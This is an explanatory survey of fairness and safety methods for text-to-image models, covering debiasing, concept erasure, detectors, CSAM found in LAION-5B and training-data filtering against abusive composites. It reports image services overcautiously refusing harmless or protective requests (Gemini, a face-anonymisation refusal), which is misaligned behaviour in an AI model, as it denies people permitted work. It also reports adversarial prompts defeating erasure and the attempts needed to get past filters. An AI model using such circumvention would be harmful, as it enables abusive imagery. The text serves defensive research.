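Using groups learned only from the prompt "a photo of a person", SelfDebias reduced the gender deviation from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians and from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors. UCE scored 0.07 and 0.20, so accuracy is about the same, but SelfDebias has the advantage of not requiring the attribute to be specified. However, its groups may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and some mixed people the researchers would have classed as Indian with people they would have classed as white.

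Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, assign a gender or race to each picture in advance. For gender, their method makes a quick preview from each random starting point and ranks the previews by CLIP's score for how male or female they look. The more male-looking half get a male target and the rest a female one, so most pictures need only a modest change. Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, the method repeatedly estimates the finished picture and adjusts the text embedding to bring the picture closer to its target. A separate term keeps the person in the picture recognisable as a doctor or a taxi driver.

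On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this reduced imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race, where 0 is an even split. The researchers counted people with a different classifier from the one that guided the pictures, which makes the result more convincing. However, each picture took 37 seconds to generate instead of 3.

In the same tests, UCE slightly increased gender imbalance, from 0.85 in the unedited model to 0.90, and from 0.73 to 0.78 on version 1.5. Vardhana and colleagues, who also used version 1.5, report instead that UCE almost balanced men and women in pictures of faces. The strength of the edit may explain the difference, since UCE's pictures in Kim and colleagues' gender test stayed closer to the originals than those of any other method. A published score for UCE may therefore depend as much on how carefully someone tuned it as on the formula.

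Methods that balance a batch also have trouble when a user wants only one picture. *Debias Anything* (2026) likewise guides a batch towards chosen proportions. With a batch of one, SelfDebias would push the single face towards resembling every group equally. A provider could avoid this blending by balancing across many users' requests. A weight edit such as UCE's changes the odds for each picture separately, so it does not need a batch.

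### Equal numbers in unequal roles

A set of images of chief executives that shows fifty women and fifty men has a gender deviation of zero, even if all the men are running meetings and all the women are smiling at the camera. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference depiction bias. It appears even when the user specifies the gender, which people often do to avoid a stereotype.

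The researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed only in the word for the person's gender. A vision-language model, instructed not to infer gender, described details such as each person's activity, gaze and clothing. The researchers built a vocabulary from these descriptions and fixed it before comparing men with women. They covered 20 occupations and four generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX.

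All four generators showed women doing the job less often than men, and idle or posing more often. This gap appeared when the prompt named an occupation but not in plain portraits. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average.

The model settles most of a picture's layout in the first 10–20% of the denoising steps. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore make the early steps follow the average of two predictions, one for a man and one for a woman, and then switch to the prompt that the user wrote:

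$$v_i=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big[v(x_i,\text{man})+v(x_i,\text{woman})\big] & i\le K\\[2pt] v(x_i,\text{requested person}) & i>K\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the model's prediction at step $i$ and $K$ is the step at which it switches. The average matters because the picture tends to keep whichever gender the early steps follow. When the man's prompt guided those steps and the woman's prompt guided the rest, three of the generators drew the requested woman in only 50–81% of pictures.

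Averaging reduced the overall gap in posture, activity and held objects by 79–97% and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures. It used about 1.2 times the usual computation. The reductions were smaller for features that form later, at 13–28% for expression and clothing and 29–40% for age.

Fair Diffusion, an earlier steering method, shows why the direction of a change needs checking here too. It had the best overall score on Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it reversed some of the differences. When the researchers added up the sizes of the gaps tied to occupations, regardless of direction, the total was 129% of the original.

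### Which proportions to aim for

None of these methods can determine the desired share. Most of the experiments use equal shares, which is simple and avoids treating today's workforce as the natural order. But for race, an equal share depends on the number of categories. A balanced set is one-third Black with Kim and colleagues' three categories, a quarter with Vardhana and colleagues' four, and a fifth with the five in *FairImagen*. None of these figures describes the population of a particular country.

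Labour statistics are the other common benchmark. They suit a user who wants a realistic picture of a workplace, but the developer has to choose a country and a year, and the model will then reproduce any exclusion reflected in the figures. In the US data that Chakraborty and colleagues used, women are 2.9% of electricians and 92.1% of hairdressers. A textbook publisher might reasonably want its pictures to show a higher proportion of female electricians.

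The deviation measure also works poorly for such uneven goals. If the goal is 2.9% women and the model draws 6%, the deviation is 1.07, which is worse than the original model's score for CEOs under an equal goal. The same pictures give a deviation of only 0.03 when it is calculated for men. Anyone who uses labour statistics as the goal should report the gap in percentage points instead.

Making shares equal is not always a matter of fairness either. Vardhana and colleagues also balanced pictures of "a peaceful moment", reducing the landscapes without people from 20 of 32 to 16. The original mix may have been monotonous, but it is hard to identify anyone it treated unfairly.

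The user's context can override both benchmarks. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 had received pictures that included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not describe the technical method, so the case is evidence about the choice of goal, not about any of the methods above.

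Critics of debiasing can fairly point out that those soldiers would have improved Gemini's score on a standard measure with equal shares as the goal. That goal was wrong for the prompt. A debiasing method should change only what the prompt leaves open. "A soldier" leaves race and gender open, but "a German soldier in 1943" largely settles them, just as "a woman chief executive" settles gender.

That is difficult to build into the existing methods. UCE changes what "doctor" contributes to every prompt, including one about a field hospital in 1916. Kim and colleagues' method would assign a female target to half of its images of medieval popes unless someone supplied a different distribution. They note that it can steer towards any chosen distribution but is not a complete solution to fairness. A developer could have a language model judge what each prompt implies and set the target distribution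 accordingly, but any errors in that judgement would carry over to the images.

A test for overcorrection would need historical and fully specified prompts as well as open ones, with a separate score for each type. The experiments on professions mostly use open prompts such as "the face of a CEO" or "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person", which mention no period or place. Good results on these prompts are weak evidence that a method would have avoided Gemini's mistake.

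### Who gets counted, and by whom

Nearly all the gender results divide people into men and women. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people, and say they did it to allow comparison with methods that handle only two attributes. They also warn that editing for the visual features of non-binary genders could create new stereotypes, which is a good reason to be cautious about adding a third visual category. But a goal of 50% men and 50% women leaves no share for anyone else, and classifiers can only sort people by how they look.

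Race is harder to measure. Gandikota and colleagues considered automatic classification too error-prone and judged their racial edits by eye, so they reported no score for UCE's improvement on race. Human labels don't fully solve the problem, since Kupssinskü and colleagues' two raters agreed on race for 96% of the original firefighter pictures but only 74% of the debiased ones. The researchers suspect that the method had blended features of several groups. If so, the low agreement is partly due to a fault in the pictures, and a classifier forced to choose one label for each face would hide that fault. Reporting how often raters agree, as this study did, at least exposes it.

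Balancing one attribute can also unbalance another. In the original Stable Diffusion, the prompt "a black person" produced a man in 48 of 100 pictures, while "a native american person" produced a man in 96. If a developer edits "doctor" so that a fifth of the pictures show Native Americans and the rest are evenly split by gender, and this skew carries over, about 59% of all the doctors will be men and almost none will be Native American women. Measuring gender and race separately can miss this kind of gap, because a set made up of equal numbers of white women and Black men would be balanced on both measures.

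Fu and colleagues respond by treating each combination as its own group, so that two genders and three races become six groups. They found that forcing the embeddings to be neutral on each attribute separately lost important visual detail. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Vardhana and colleagues' two genders, four races and three age bands make 24, which leaves about four pictures for each in a set of a hundred. In their results, the distance from an even distribution fell from 0.317 to 0.015 for gender alone, but only from 0.385 to 0.297 for all three attributes together. UCE's distance on the combined test was 0.314.

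### Whether the balance lasts

People often fine-tune a model after downloading it, for instance to produce a particular style. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether UCE's gender edits survive this. The researchers used UCE to balance gender in six professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model further on images unrelated to gender, either 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto* or a few photographs each of objects and pets.

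The paper describes its figures as deviations, but they behave like the share of one gender, with 0.5 as an even split. The table gives the average share across the six professions and the average distance from 50%, calculated from the individual figures. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The other three methods are widely used alternatives.

| Model | Average share | Average distance from 50% |
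|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 29 points |
| Edited | 0.55 | 5 points |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 0.61 | 13 points |
| Edited, then DoRA | 0.55 | 10 points |
| Edited, then LoRA | 0.49 | 14 points |
| Edited, then DreamBooth | 0.59 | 10 points |

LoRA moved teachers to 0.24 and hairdressers to 0.78. These errors cancelled out in the average, so LoRA looks best in the first column, but it is the worst of the four in the second.

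Between 60% and 80% of the improvement in gender balance survived fine-tuning, depending on the type, so He and colleagues' conclusion that edits generally fail to persist is too strong for gender. Some of the apparent loss may also be noise, because the researchers generated only 30 pictures per profession. With so few pictures, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 7 percentage points away from an even split.

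The loss still matters because it can happen unintentionally. Someone who fine-tunes a model to draw ninjas has no reason to check its pictures of teachers and may not know that an earlier developer had balanced them. He et al. recommend editing the model again after fine-tuning. This takes little compute with a closed-form method, but someone must first count the pictures again.

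## Keeping sexual and violent content out of generated images

A debiased model can occasionally produce an unbalanced set of pictures of teachers without much harm, but for the developer of a school app, one explicit picture on a pupil's screen is a failure. Evaluating abuse prevention therefore means counting the unsafe pictures a model still produces, which first requires deciding which pictures are unsafe.

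### Deciding which pictures are unsafe

Nudity appears in breast-screening leaflets, life drawing and pornography. A picture of a wounded civilian could illustrate a news report or entertain people who enjoy gore. Pictures made for such different uses may look very similar, and an image model has no information about their purpose or audience.

Xie and colleagues use the common label "not safe for work" (NSFW) for nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) started from a broader definition, anything that might offend, threaten or cause anxiety when viewed. They narrowed it to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They acknowledged that people and cultures disagree, and that a professional artist needs different limits from a four-year-old.

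Experiments use automated detectors to determine whether an image counts as sexual or violent. Schramowski and colleagues used two, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet finds and labels parts of the body. Q16 was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (praiseworthy), and it flags images that resemble those with an average rating below 2.5. An image therefore counts as violent in such a study if it resembles photographs that American raters disapproved of, and this measure may not distinguish a photograph documenting cruelty from one celebrating it.

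Studies that use NudeNet can also differ in what they count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals, while Gandikota and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on the fine-tuning method ESD, counted nine kinds of exposed body part.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, show how much the choice of detector matters. They scored several edited models with NudeNet and again with a stricter rule that combined NudeNet's confidence with two questions to a vision-language model. The stricter rule counted only recognisable explicit anatomy and ignored male chests, swimwear and blurred areas. The table gives the percentage of pictures each detector flagged when the prompts asked for nudity.

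| Model | NudeNet | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.1 | 35.6 |
| ESD | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| UCE | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| VisualErase | 1.7 | 0.0 |

ESD looks slightly better than UCE when measured with NudeNet and slightly worse with the stricter rule. Results from the two measures differed more when the researchers attacked their own method, VisualErase, with automatically optimised prompts. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, and the stricter rule flagged none. NudeNet's false alarms included clothed people, armour and puppets.

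The stricter rule, by contrast, raised no false alarms on the 83 labelled pictures that the researchers used to set its thresholds, but it missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. That tradeoff is reasonable for measuring whether an attack really recovered nudity, but the school would probably prefer a few false alarms to missed explicit pictures.

### A benchmark of ordinary-looking prompts

Schramowski and colleagues also built the benchmark that most later work uses, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts with 26 terms related to their seven categories and took up to 250 results for each term. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Many of them look harmless because the search matched terms to the images rather than to the wording of the prompts. An automatic toxicity checker flagged only 1.5% of the set.

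Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced pictures that NudeNet or Q16 flagged 39% of the time, and a blocklist of offensive words would have missed most of the problem. When neutral prompts differed only in the country they named, 35% of the pictures on average contained explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data had a similar skew. A model can therefore sexualise people even when the user didn't ask for nudity, so unsafe content is partly a problem of bias.

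### Steering each picture away from unsafe content

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights alone and changes the guidance during generation. Besides the two noise estimates of ordinary classifier-free guidance, SLD makes a third, for a written description of unsafe content, and subtracts a correction $\gamma$ based on it:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z,c_p)-\epsilon(z)-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon(z,c_S)-\epsilon(z)\big]$$

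Here $z$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon(z)$ is the estimate with an empty prompt, $c_p$ is the user's prompt, $c_S$ is the unsafe description and $s$ is the usual guidance strength. The factor $\mu$ decides where the correction applies. SLD calculates it separately for every number in the picture's compressed grid:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;k\,|\epsilon(z,c_p)-\epsilon(z,c_S)|\big)&\text{if }\epsilon(z,c_p)-\epsilon(z,c_S)<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

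The threshold $\lambda$ controls how much of the grid SLD corrects, and $k$ controls how strongly. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the paper's explanation describes a cap at 1.)

Suppose at one point in the grid the estimate is 0 for the empty prompt, 0.010 for the user's prompt and 0.012 for the unsafe description. The user's estimate minus the unsafe one is −0.002. In the weakest setting, with $\lambda=0$ and $k=200$, this is below the threshold $\lambda$, so $\mu=200\times0.002=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.4\times0.012=0.0048$. Subtracting $\gamma$ roughly halves the prompt's pull, from 0.010 to 0.0052. With $k=2{,}000$, $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1 and the pull becomes −0.002, slightly away from what the user requested.

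SLD usually starts correcting after a few steps, so that the overall composition can form first. It also uses momentum to strengthen corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The weakest removes superficial blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the two strongest add more clothing, such as a dress. The strongest setting applies the correction from the first step and almost everywhere.

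That setting reduced the share of flagged pictures from 39% to 9%, and the researchers think most of the remaining ones were false alarms. A plain negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt with the unsafe description, left 18% flagged. Image quality measured by FID worsened from 14.4 to 18.8, although participants in a user study judged the SLD picture equal or better about 63% of the time.

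SLD works only because the model has already learned what unsafe content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such images from the training data. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for nudity and violence, but it cannot justify keeping illegal images.

### Training the model to steer itself

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) turns a similar kind of steering into a permanent change to the weights. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the pictures they want the edited model to produce. If $P^*$ is the original model's distribution over pictures $x$, and $c$ is the concept to erase, the new distribution should satisfy

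$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the larger the denominator and the rarer the picture becomes. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule gives $P^*(c\mid x)=P^*(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P^*(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ eliminates $P(c)$, which does not depend on the picture:

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P^*(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log P^*(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P^*(x)\big]$$

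A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to this kind of gradient, so the same equation holds for noise estimates. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the resulting training objective as

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\Big(\epsilon^*(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is a partly denoised picture, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model in training and $\epsilon^*$ is a frozen copy of the original. The large bracket is classifier-free guidance with a minus sign. It is what the original model would predict if someone pushed it away from the concept.

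In each training step, the model being trained partly generates a picture of the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The weights of the model being trained are then adjusted to move its own estimate for the concept towards a target that combines those two estimates. ESD repeats this step 1,000 times and needs only the concept's name, not photographs.

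How well ESD removes nudity depends heavily on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to form a body whether or not the prompt mentions one. With $\eta=3$, the detectors flagged 23% of images generated from the sexual I2P prompts after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

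Increasing the erasure strength $\eta$ removes more nudity but also does more damage to images of other things. With $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity that NudeNet had found and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With $\eta=10$, it removed 92% of the nudity but reduced accuracy by 34%.

The table compares the two methods on I2P by the percentage of pictures that NudeNet or Q16 flagged. These results, from 2022 and 2023, are mainly of historical interest. The last column shows an ESD model trained to erase SLD's whole description of unsafe content, with $\eta=1$ as in the column before it.

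| Category | Original | SLD, medium | SLD, strongest | ESD, "nudity" | ESD, full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35 | 14 | 6 | 16 | 17 |
| Violence | 43 | 23 | 14 | 37 | 24 |
| Shocking | 52 | 30 | 13 | 41 | 16 |
| Hate | 40 | 20 | 9 | 25 | 17 |

Erasing "nudity" does little to reduce violence, so a developer has to target violence separately. Erasing the full description reduces violence and removes sexual content almost as well. Which method seems better again depends on the detector. Gandikota and colleagues conclude from NudeNet's counts that ESD removes nudity more effectively than SLD, but here, with the two detectors combined, SLD's strongest setting leaves less than half as much flagged sexual content as ESD.

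### Stable Diffusion 2 and its filtered training data

Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still produce nudity after its developers had filtered the training data (see the section on removal). How well the filter appears to have worked depends on how researchers measure it.

| Test | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with exposed body parts, all I2P prompts | 796 | 417 | 48% |
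| Pictures flagged by NudeNet or Q16, sexual I2P prompts | 35% | 29% | 17% |
| Explicit nudity, neutral prompts naming a country | 36% | 12% | 67% |

The filter helped most when the user had not asked for anything sexual, and least with prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected because they led to sexual pictures. The result on those prompts is more worrying for a school, since some pupils will try to generate sexual pictures. The filter had no effect on violence, which the detectors flagged in 43% of pictures before and 44% after.

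Schramowski and colleagues note that the filtering did not extend to the text encoder, which was trained separately. Version 2.0 also used a different encoder from version 1.4, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Isolating it would require training the same model with and without the explicit images, and Gandikota and colleagues note that the cost makes such causal claims hard to establish. They also mention users' reports that the filtering made images worse.

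SLD reduced flagged sexual content further without retraining, to 6% on version 1.4 and 5% on version 2.0. Filtering the data and steering the output therefore work together, but when people can download the model, one is easier to undo than the other.

### Why open weights need built-in protection

Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can leave out SLD, just as they can leave out Stable Diffusion's output filter. Schramowski and colleagues found a public image site that was already generating pictures the filter would have blocked. Protection for an open-weight model therefore has to be part of the model itself.

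Building erasure into the model's weights can also save a hosted service money, because it usually adds nothing to the cost of each picture. *Concept Acupuncturist* measured three methods that work during generation instead. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast model, they increased the time per picture by 14% to 126%, which the paper estimates would add $110 to $960 per million pictures.

But a built-in protection is not necessarily permanent. *Concept Acupuncturist* considers attackers who download a model and use simple tricks, such as leaving out an add-on, but it does not hold the provider responsible once someone modifies the weights. This excludes a common case, because people often modify the weights of open models. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that most erasure research gives little attention to whether an edit survives later fine-tuning.

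### Replacing a layer that every prompt passes through

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, present a built-in method for newer models, called BLOCK. SD3.5, Flux and Infinity all have a small layer that converts the text encoder's output into a form that the image network can use. All information from the prompt has to pass through this kind of layer. (SD3.5 and Flux have a second one, for a summary of the whole prompt, and BLOCK replaces both.)

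BLOCK first trains a substitute, called a transcoder, to reproduce the layer's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$h=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $h$ is 16 times as long as $x$, but TopK keeps only its 32 largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each number in $h$ represents a feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains what that feature adds to the output. Because only a few features are active at once, most features tend to represent something fairly specific.

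To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that its words activate and pairs each one, $i$, with a feature $j$ that an empty prompt activates. It then overwrites the first feature's column:

$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\leftarrow\frac{h_\varnothing^{(j)}}{h_t^{(i)}}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_\varnothing$ are the activations for the target and the empty prompt. When the target's name activates feature $i$ with strength $h_t^{(i)}$, that strength cancels out, and the feature contributes what it would have for the empty prompt. Like UCE's moderation edit, BLOCK therefore replaces the target with the empty prompt, but it does so by changing the contributions of a few features rather than matrices throughout the network.

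Training the substitute takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, and each erasure then takes about a second. BLOCK slows generation by 0.17 to 0.60 seconds per image.

The main tests erased styles and objects. A vision-language model judged whether each picture still showed the target. The table gives percentages, and the "no edit" column shows how often the judge failed to recognise the requested style before any erasure.

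| Model | Style absent, no edit | Style absent, UCE | Style absent, BLOCK | Object absent, UCE | Object absent, BLOCK | Other objects kept, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 37.9 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 84.5 | 68.0 | 93.0 |
| Flux | 68.2 | 67.4 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 96.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 68.6 | 86.8 | 72.5 | 91.2 | 84.5 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 95.7 |

BLOCK beat UCE on everything except objects in SD3.5. The style results look better than they are, because the unedited models often failed to produce a recognisable style. On Flux, UCE did no better than the unedited model.

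BLOCK's value against abuse has to be inferred mostly from these results. Kumar and colleagues did run I2P on Flux, where nudity detections fell from 605 to 153. UCE reduced them to 173, so BLOCK's advantage there was mainly in image quality, with an FID of 22.8 against UCE's 30.7. In a separate test on SD3.5, adversarial prompts succeeded 35.6% of the time against BLOCK, compared with 67.3% against the original model. That is a substantial improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a school.

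Violence may be harder to block because it covers many kinds of scene that share few words. BLOCK's substitute layer learned its features mainly from prompts about particular objects and styles. When the researchers left half of the styles out of training, BLOCK erased those styles in only 52.6% of SD3.5's pictures, compared with 71.2% for the styles included. Developers who want to block violence would probably need to include many descriptions of it in the training prompts.

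A user cannot simply switch BLOCK off, as they can with SLD, but the rest of the network keeps its original weights and someone with full access can change any layer. Kumar and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the change non-removable even for someone who has the weights. They acknowledge that BLOCK may not cover every adversarial setting and that attacks designed specifically for these newer models are still to come.

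### What blocking costs artists, teachers and health workers

SLD's description of unsafe content has 20 terms, including nudity, blood, bodily fluids, weapons and suffering. Most of these also describe legitimate pictures, such as an illustration of wound care for a nurse, a battlefield scene for a history teacher or a nude figure for a painter. Protection on a hosted service affects these users differently from protection inside the weights.

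Hosted filters tend to block too much. Schramowski and colleagues did not use Stable Diffusion's own output filter to measure their results because it raised so many false alarms, though they thought it suitable for warning users. NudeNet would be a poor filter for a figure-drawing class because it also flags clothed people and male torsos.

Xiang and colleagues ran into such a refusal in September 2026, when they asked a commercial image service to replace a celebrity's face with an anonymous one. The service rejected the finished picture, then rejected a reworded request under a rule about public figures. This single case did not involve nudity, but it shows how a rule against abusing someone's likeness can block an attempt to protect it.

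When a model refuses a request, users at least know what happened. A model with edited weights may draw the painter's figure in a dress or leave the wound out of the nurse's illustration without any explanation. For a medical leaflet, a plausible but wrong picture could be worse than none. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to disclose which content it suppresses, partly because the same technique could be used for censorship. That advice applies at least as much to models with edited weights.

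Standard tests barely detect these losses. ESD's quality scores come from a set of everyday photo captions that contains no nudity, and BLOCK's retention scores come from unrelated styles and objects. A model could score perfectly on both and still be useless for teaching anatomy. A fairer test would include medical, artistic and documentary prompts and have nurses, artists and teachers judge the images.

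A hosted service can also set different limits for different customers. It could give a hospital a lenient filter. For a school, it could combine SLD's strongest setting with an output filter, as Schramowski and colleagues recommend for children. A developer who publishes weights can release strict and lenient versions, but anyone can then download the lenient one.

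## Abusive images built from permitted parts

A hospital may need a model that can draw nudity, and a school needs one that can draw children. Each request is reasonable, but a model that can do both may also be able to combine them into a sexual image of a child. Sexual deepfakes also combine permitted content. A portrait of a woman and a nude figure study are each harmless, but putting her face on a nude body without her consent is abusive.

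Models can produce abusive images from permitted parts because they can combine things that never appeared together in their training data, an ability called compositional generalisation. This ability also accounts for much of their usefulness, since people rarely want pictures that already exist. Meta's (2024) child safety commitments give adult sexual content and non-sexual depictions of children as an example of concepts that some models can combine. Deleting every known abusive image from the training data therefore doesn't solve the problem. To keep the combination out of the model, the developer has to leave out one of the legitimate parts.

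To prevent sexual deepfakes, developers can erase either people's likenesses or nudity from a model. Erasing a likeness protects only the people who ask for it, and does little if a user supplies the photograph. Erasing nudity protects everyone at once, but makes the model less useful to painters and nurses, who may need nude images for their work. For sexual images of children, erasing one person at a time makes no sense, so developers have to choose between erasing children in general and erasing sexual content in general.

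It would be better to erase only the combination, but a closed-form edit such as UCE's is badly suited to that. Suppose two lawful concepts have the embeddings $a$ and $b$, and the embedding of their combination is simply the sum. If the edit preserves both concepts exactly, then

$$W(a+b)=Wa+Wb=W^{\text{old}}a+W^{\text{old}}b=W^{\text{old}}(a+b)$$

and the combination keeps its old output whatever destination the developer chooses. Real text encoders do more than add embeddings, so an edit has some room to work. But when a prompt names the two concepts in separate words, each word still contributes its own key and value, and the edit has left both nearly intact. An output filter avoids this difficulty because it judges the whole picture, but it only protects a model that the provider hosts.

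### Abuse material in LAION-5B

Developers still have to remove known abusive images from training data, because each one records a crime against a real child. For years, they trained image models on data that contained some. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it using LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the open web. Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) that the list included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024).

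The researchers used hashing, which computes a short fingerprint from each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Hashing spares people from looking at the pictures, but it can only find images that have already been identified. As SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes, the team also checked only a subset of the files, so the true number of abuse images is probably higher.

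Because LAION-5B is a list of links, its maintainers could clean it by deleting entries, and in 2024 they republished it with thousands of links removed. This did not change the copies people had already made or the models already trained on it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The Stanford team asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download.

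The confirmed images account for roughly one in five million links. That figure is not enough to determine how much of what the models can produce comes from these images and how much comes from combining lawful pictures.

### Keeping children and adult content apart

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse online, proposed addressing the combination before training. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human and several companies, asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It rates the expected impact of this measure as significant, the higher of its two grades.

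US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, so every such image needs two parts, the sexual conduct and the minor. A model that has learned only one of them cannot combine the two. Removing the other from the training data works only if the developer can find nearly every example of it, the model cannot infer it from the remaining data, and users cannot supply it later.

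Thorn's recommendation lets the developer choose which part to drop. A company that makes picture books would naturally drop the adult content. But sexual content is hard to define, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still produce nudity after its developers filtered the training data. "A person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category. A more drastic option is to remove all people. The developers of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, tried this and then could not get the model to draw anyone, but few customers would want such a model.

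Companies have promised less than Thorn recommended. Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed a set of principles in April 2024, and Invoke joined them in July. The principles, published by Thorn (2024), commit them to "address the risk" of training data that contains both depictions of children and adult sexual content. A company could claim to have met that commitment by using an output filter. Stability AI went further in its own statement, *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, by committing to separate the two.

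A year later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several leading companies had filtered their training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but that more of them needed a strategy for permitted content that can be combined into abusive images. It also warned that general filters for adult content can miss signals specific to CSAM. The companies supplied the progress figures, which Thorn did not verify.

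### How many children a filter misses

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of the proposal in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first checked whether a developer could find the pictures of children in a dataset. They compared more than 20 automatic methods on captioned web pictures labelled by hand, about 10,000 from the CC3M collection and about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a set of pictures with human faces. They counted drawings of children and pictures that show only part of a child's body.

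The table gives the best method of each kind. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of pictures without a child that the method would have removed.

| What the method examined | CC3M, children found (%) | CC3M, wrongly flagged (%) | LAION-Face, children found (%) | LAION-Face, wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Picture only | 87.9 | 10.9 | 86.1 | 7.1 |
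| Both | 93.9 | 35.0 | 92.4 | 13.3 |

Captions help because they sometimes mention a child the image detector missed. But the method that found the most children would also have discarded more than a third of the other pictures in CC3M's labelled set.

The best method finds 93.9% of the pictures of children. In a collection of a billion pictures where about 7% show children, as in CC3M, it would miss about 4.3 million of them. Creţu and colleagues also estimate that labelling LAION-2B-en, a common training set of about two billion pictures, would take between 10 and 476 years if a developer processed the pictures one at a time. A large company could spread the work over many processors or pay people to do it, but a small developer probably could not.

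### Counting the attempts a user needs

A filter that misses some children could still be useful if it made abusive images very hard to produce. Creţu and colleagues therefore needed a measure of difficulty. If one attempt succeeds with probability $r$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Their measure is the smallest $n$ for which this reaches a chosen probability, such as 95%.

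| Success rate per attempt, $r$ | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The number of tries a user needs to get past a safeguard is more informative than a success rate for judging abuse prevention. If a safeguard stops 80% of attempts, a persistent user would probably get past it within 14 tries, even though that rate may look respectable. If it stops 99.9%, the user needs thousands of tries, which gives the provider of a hosted model many more chances to notice and close the account.

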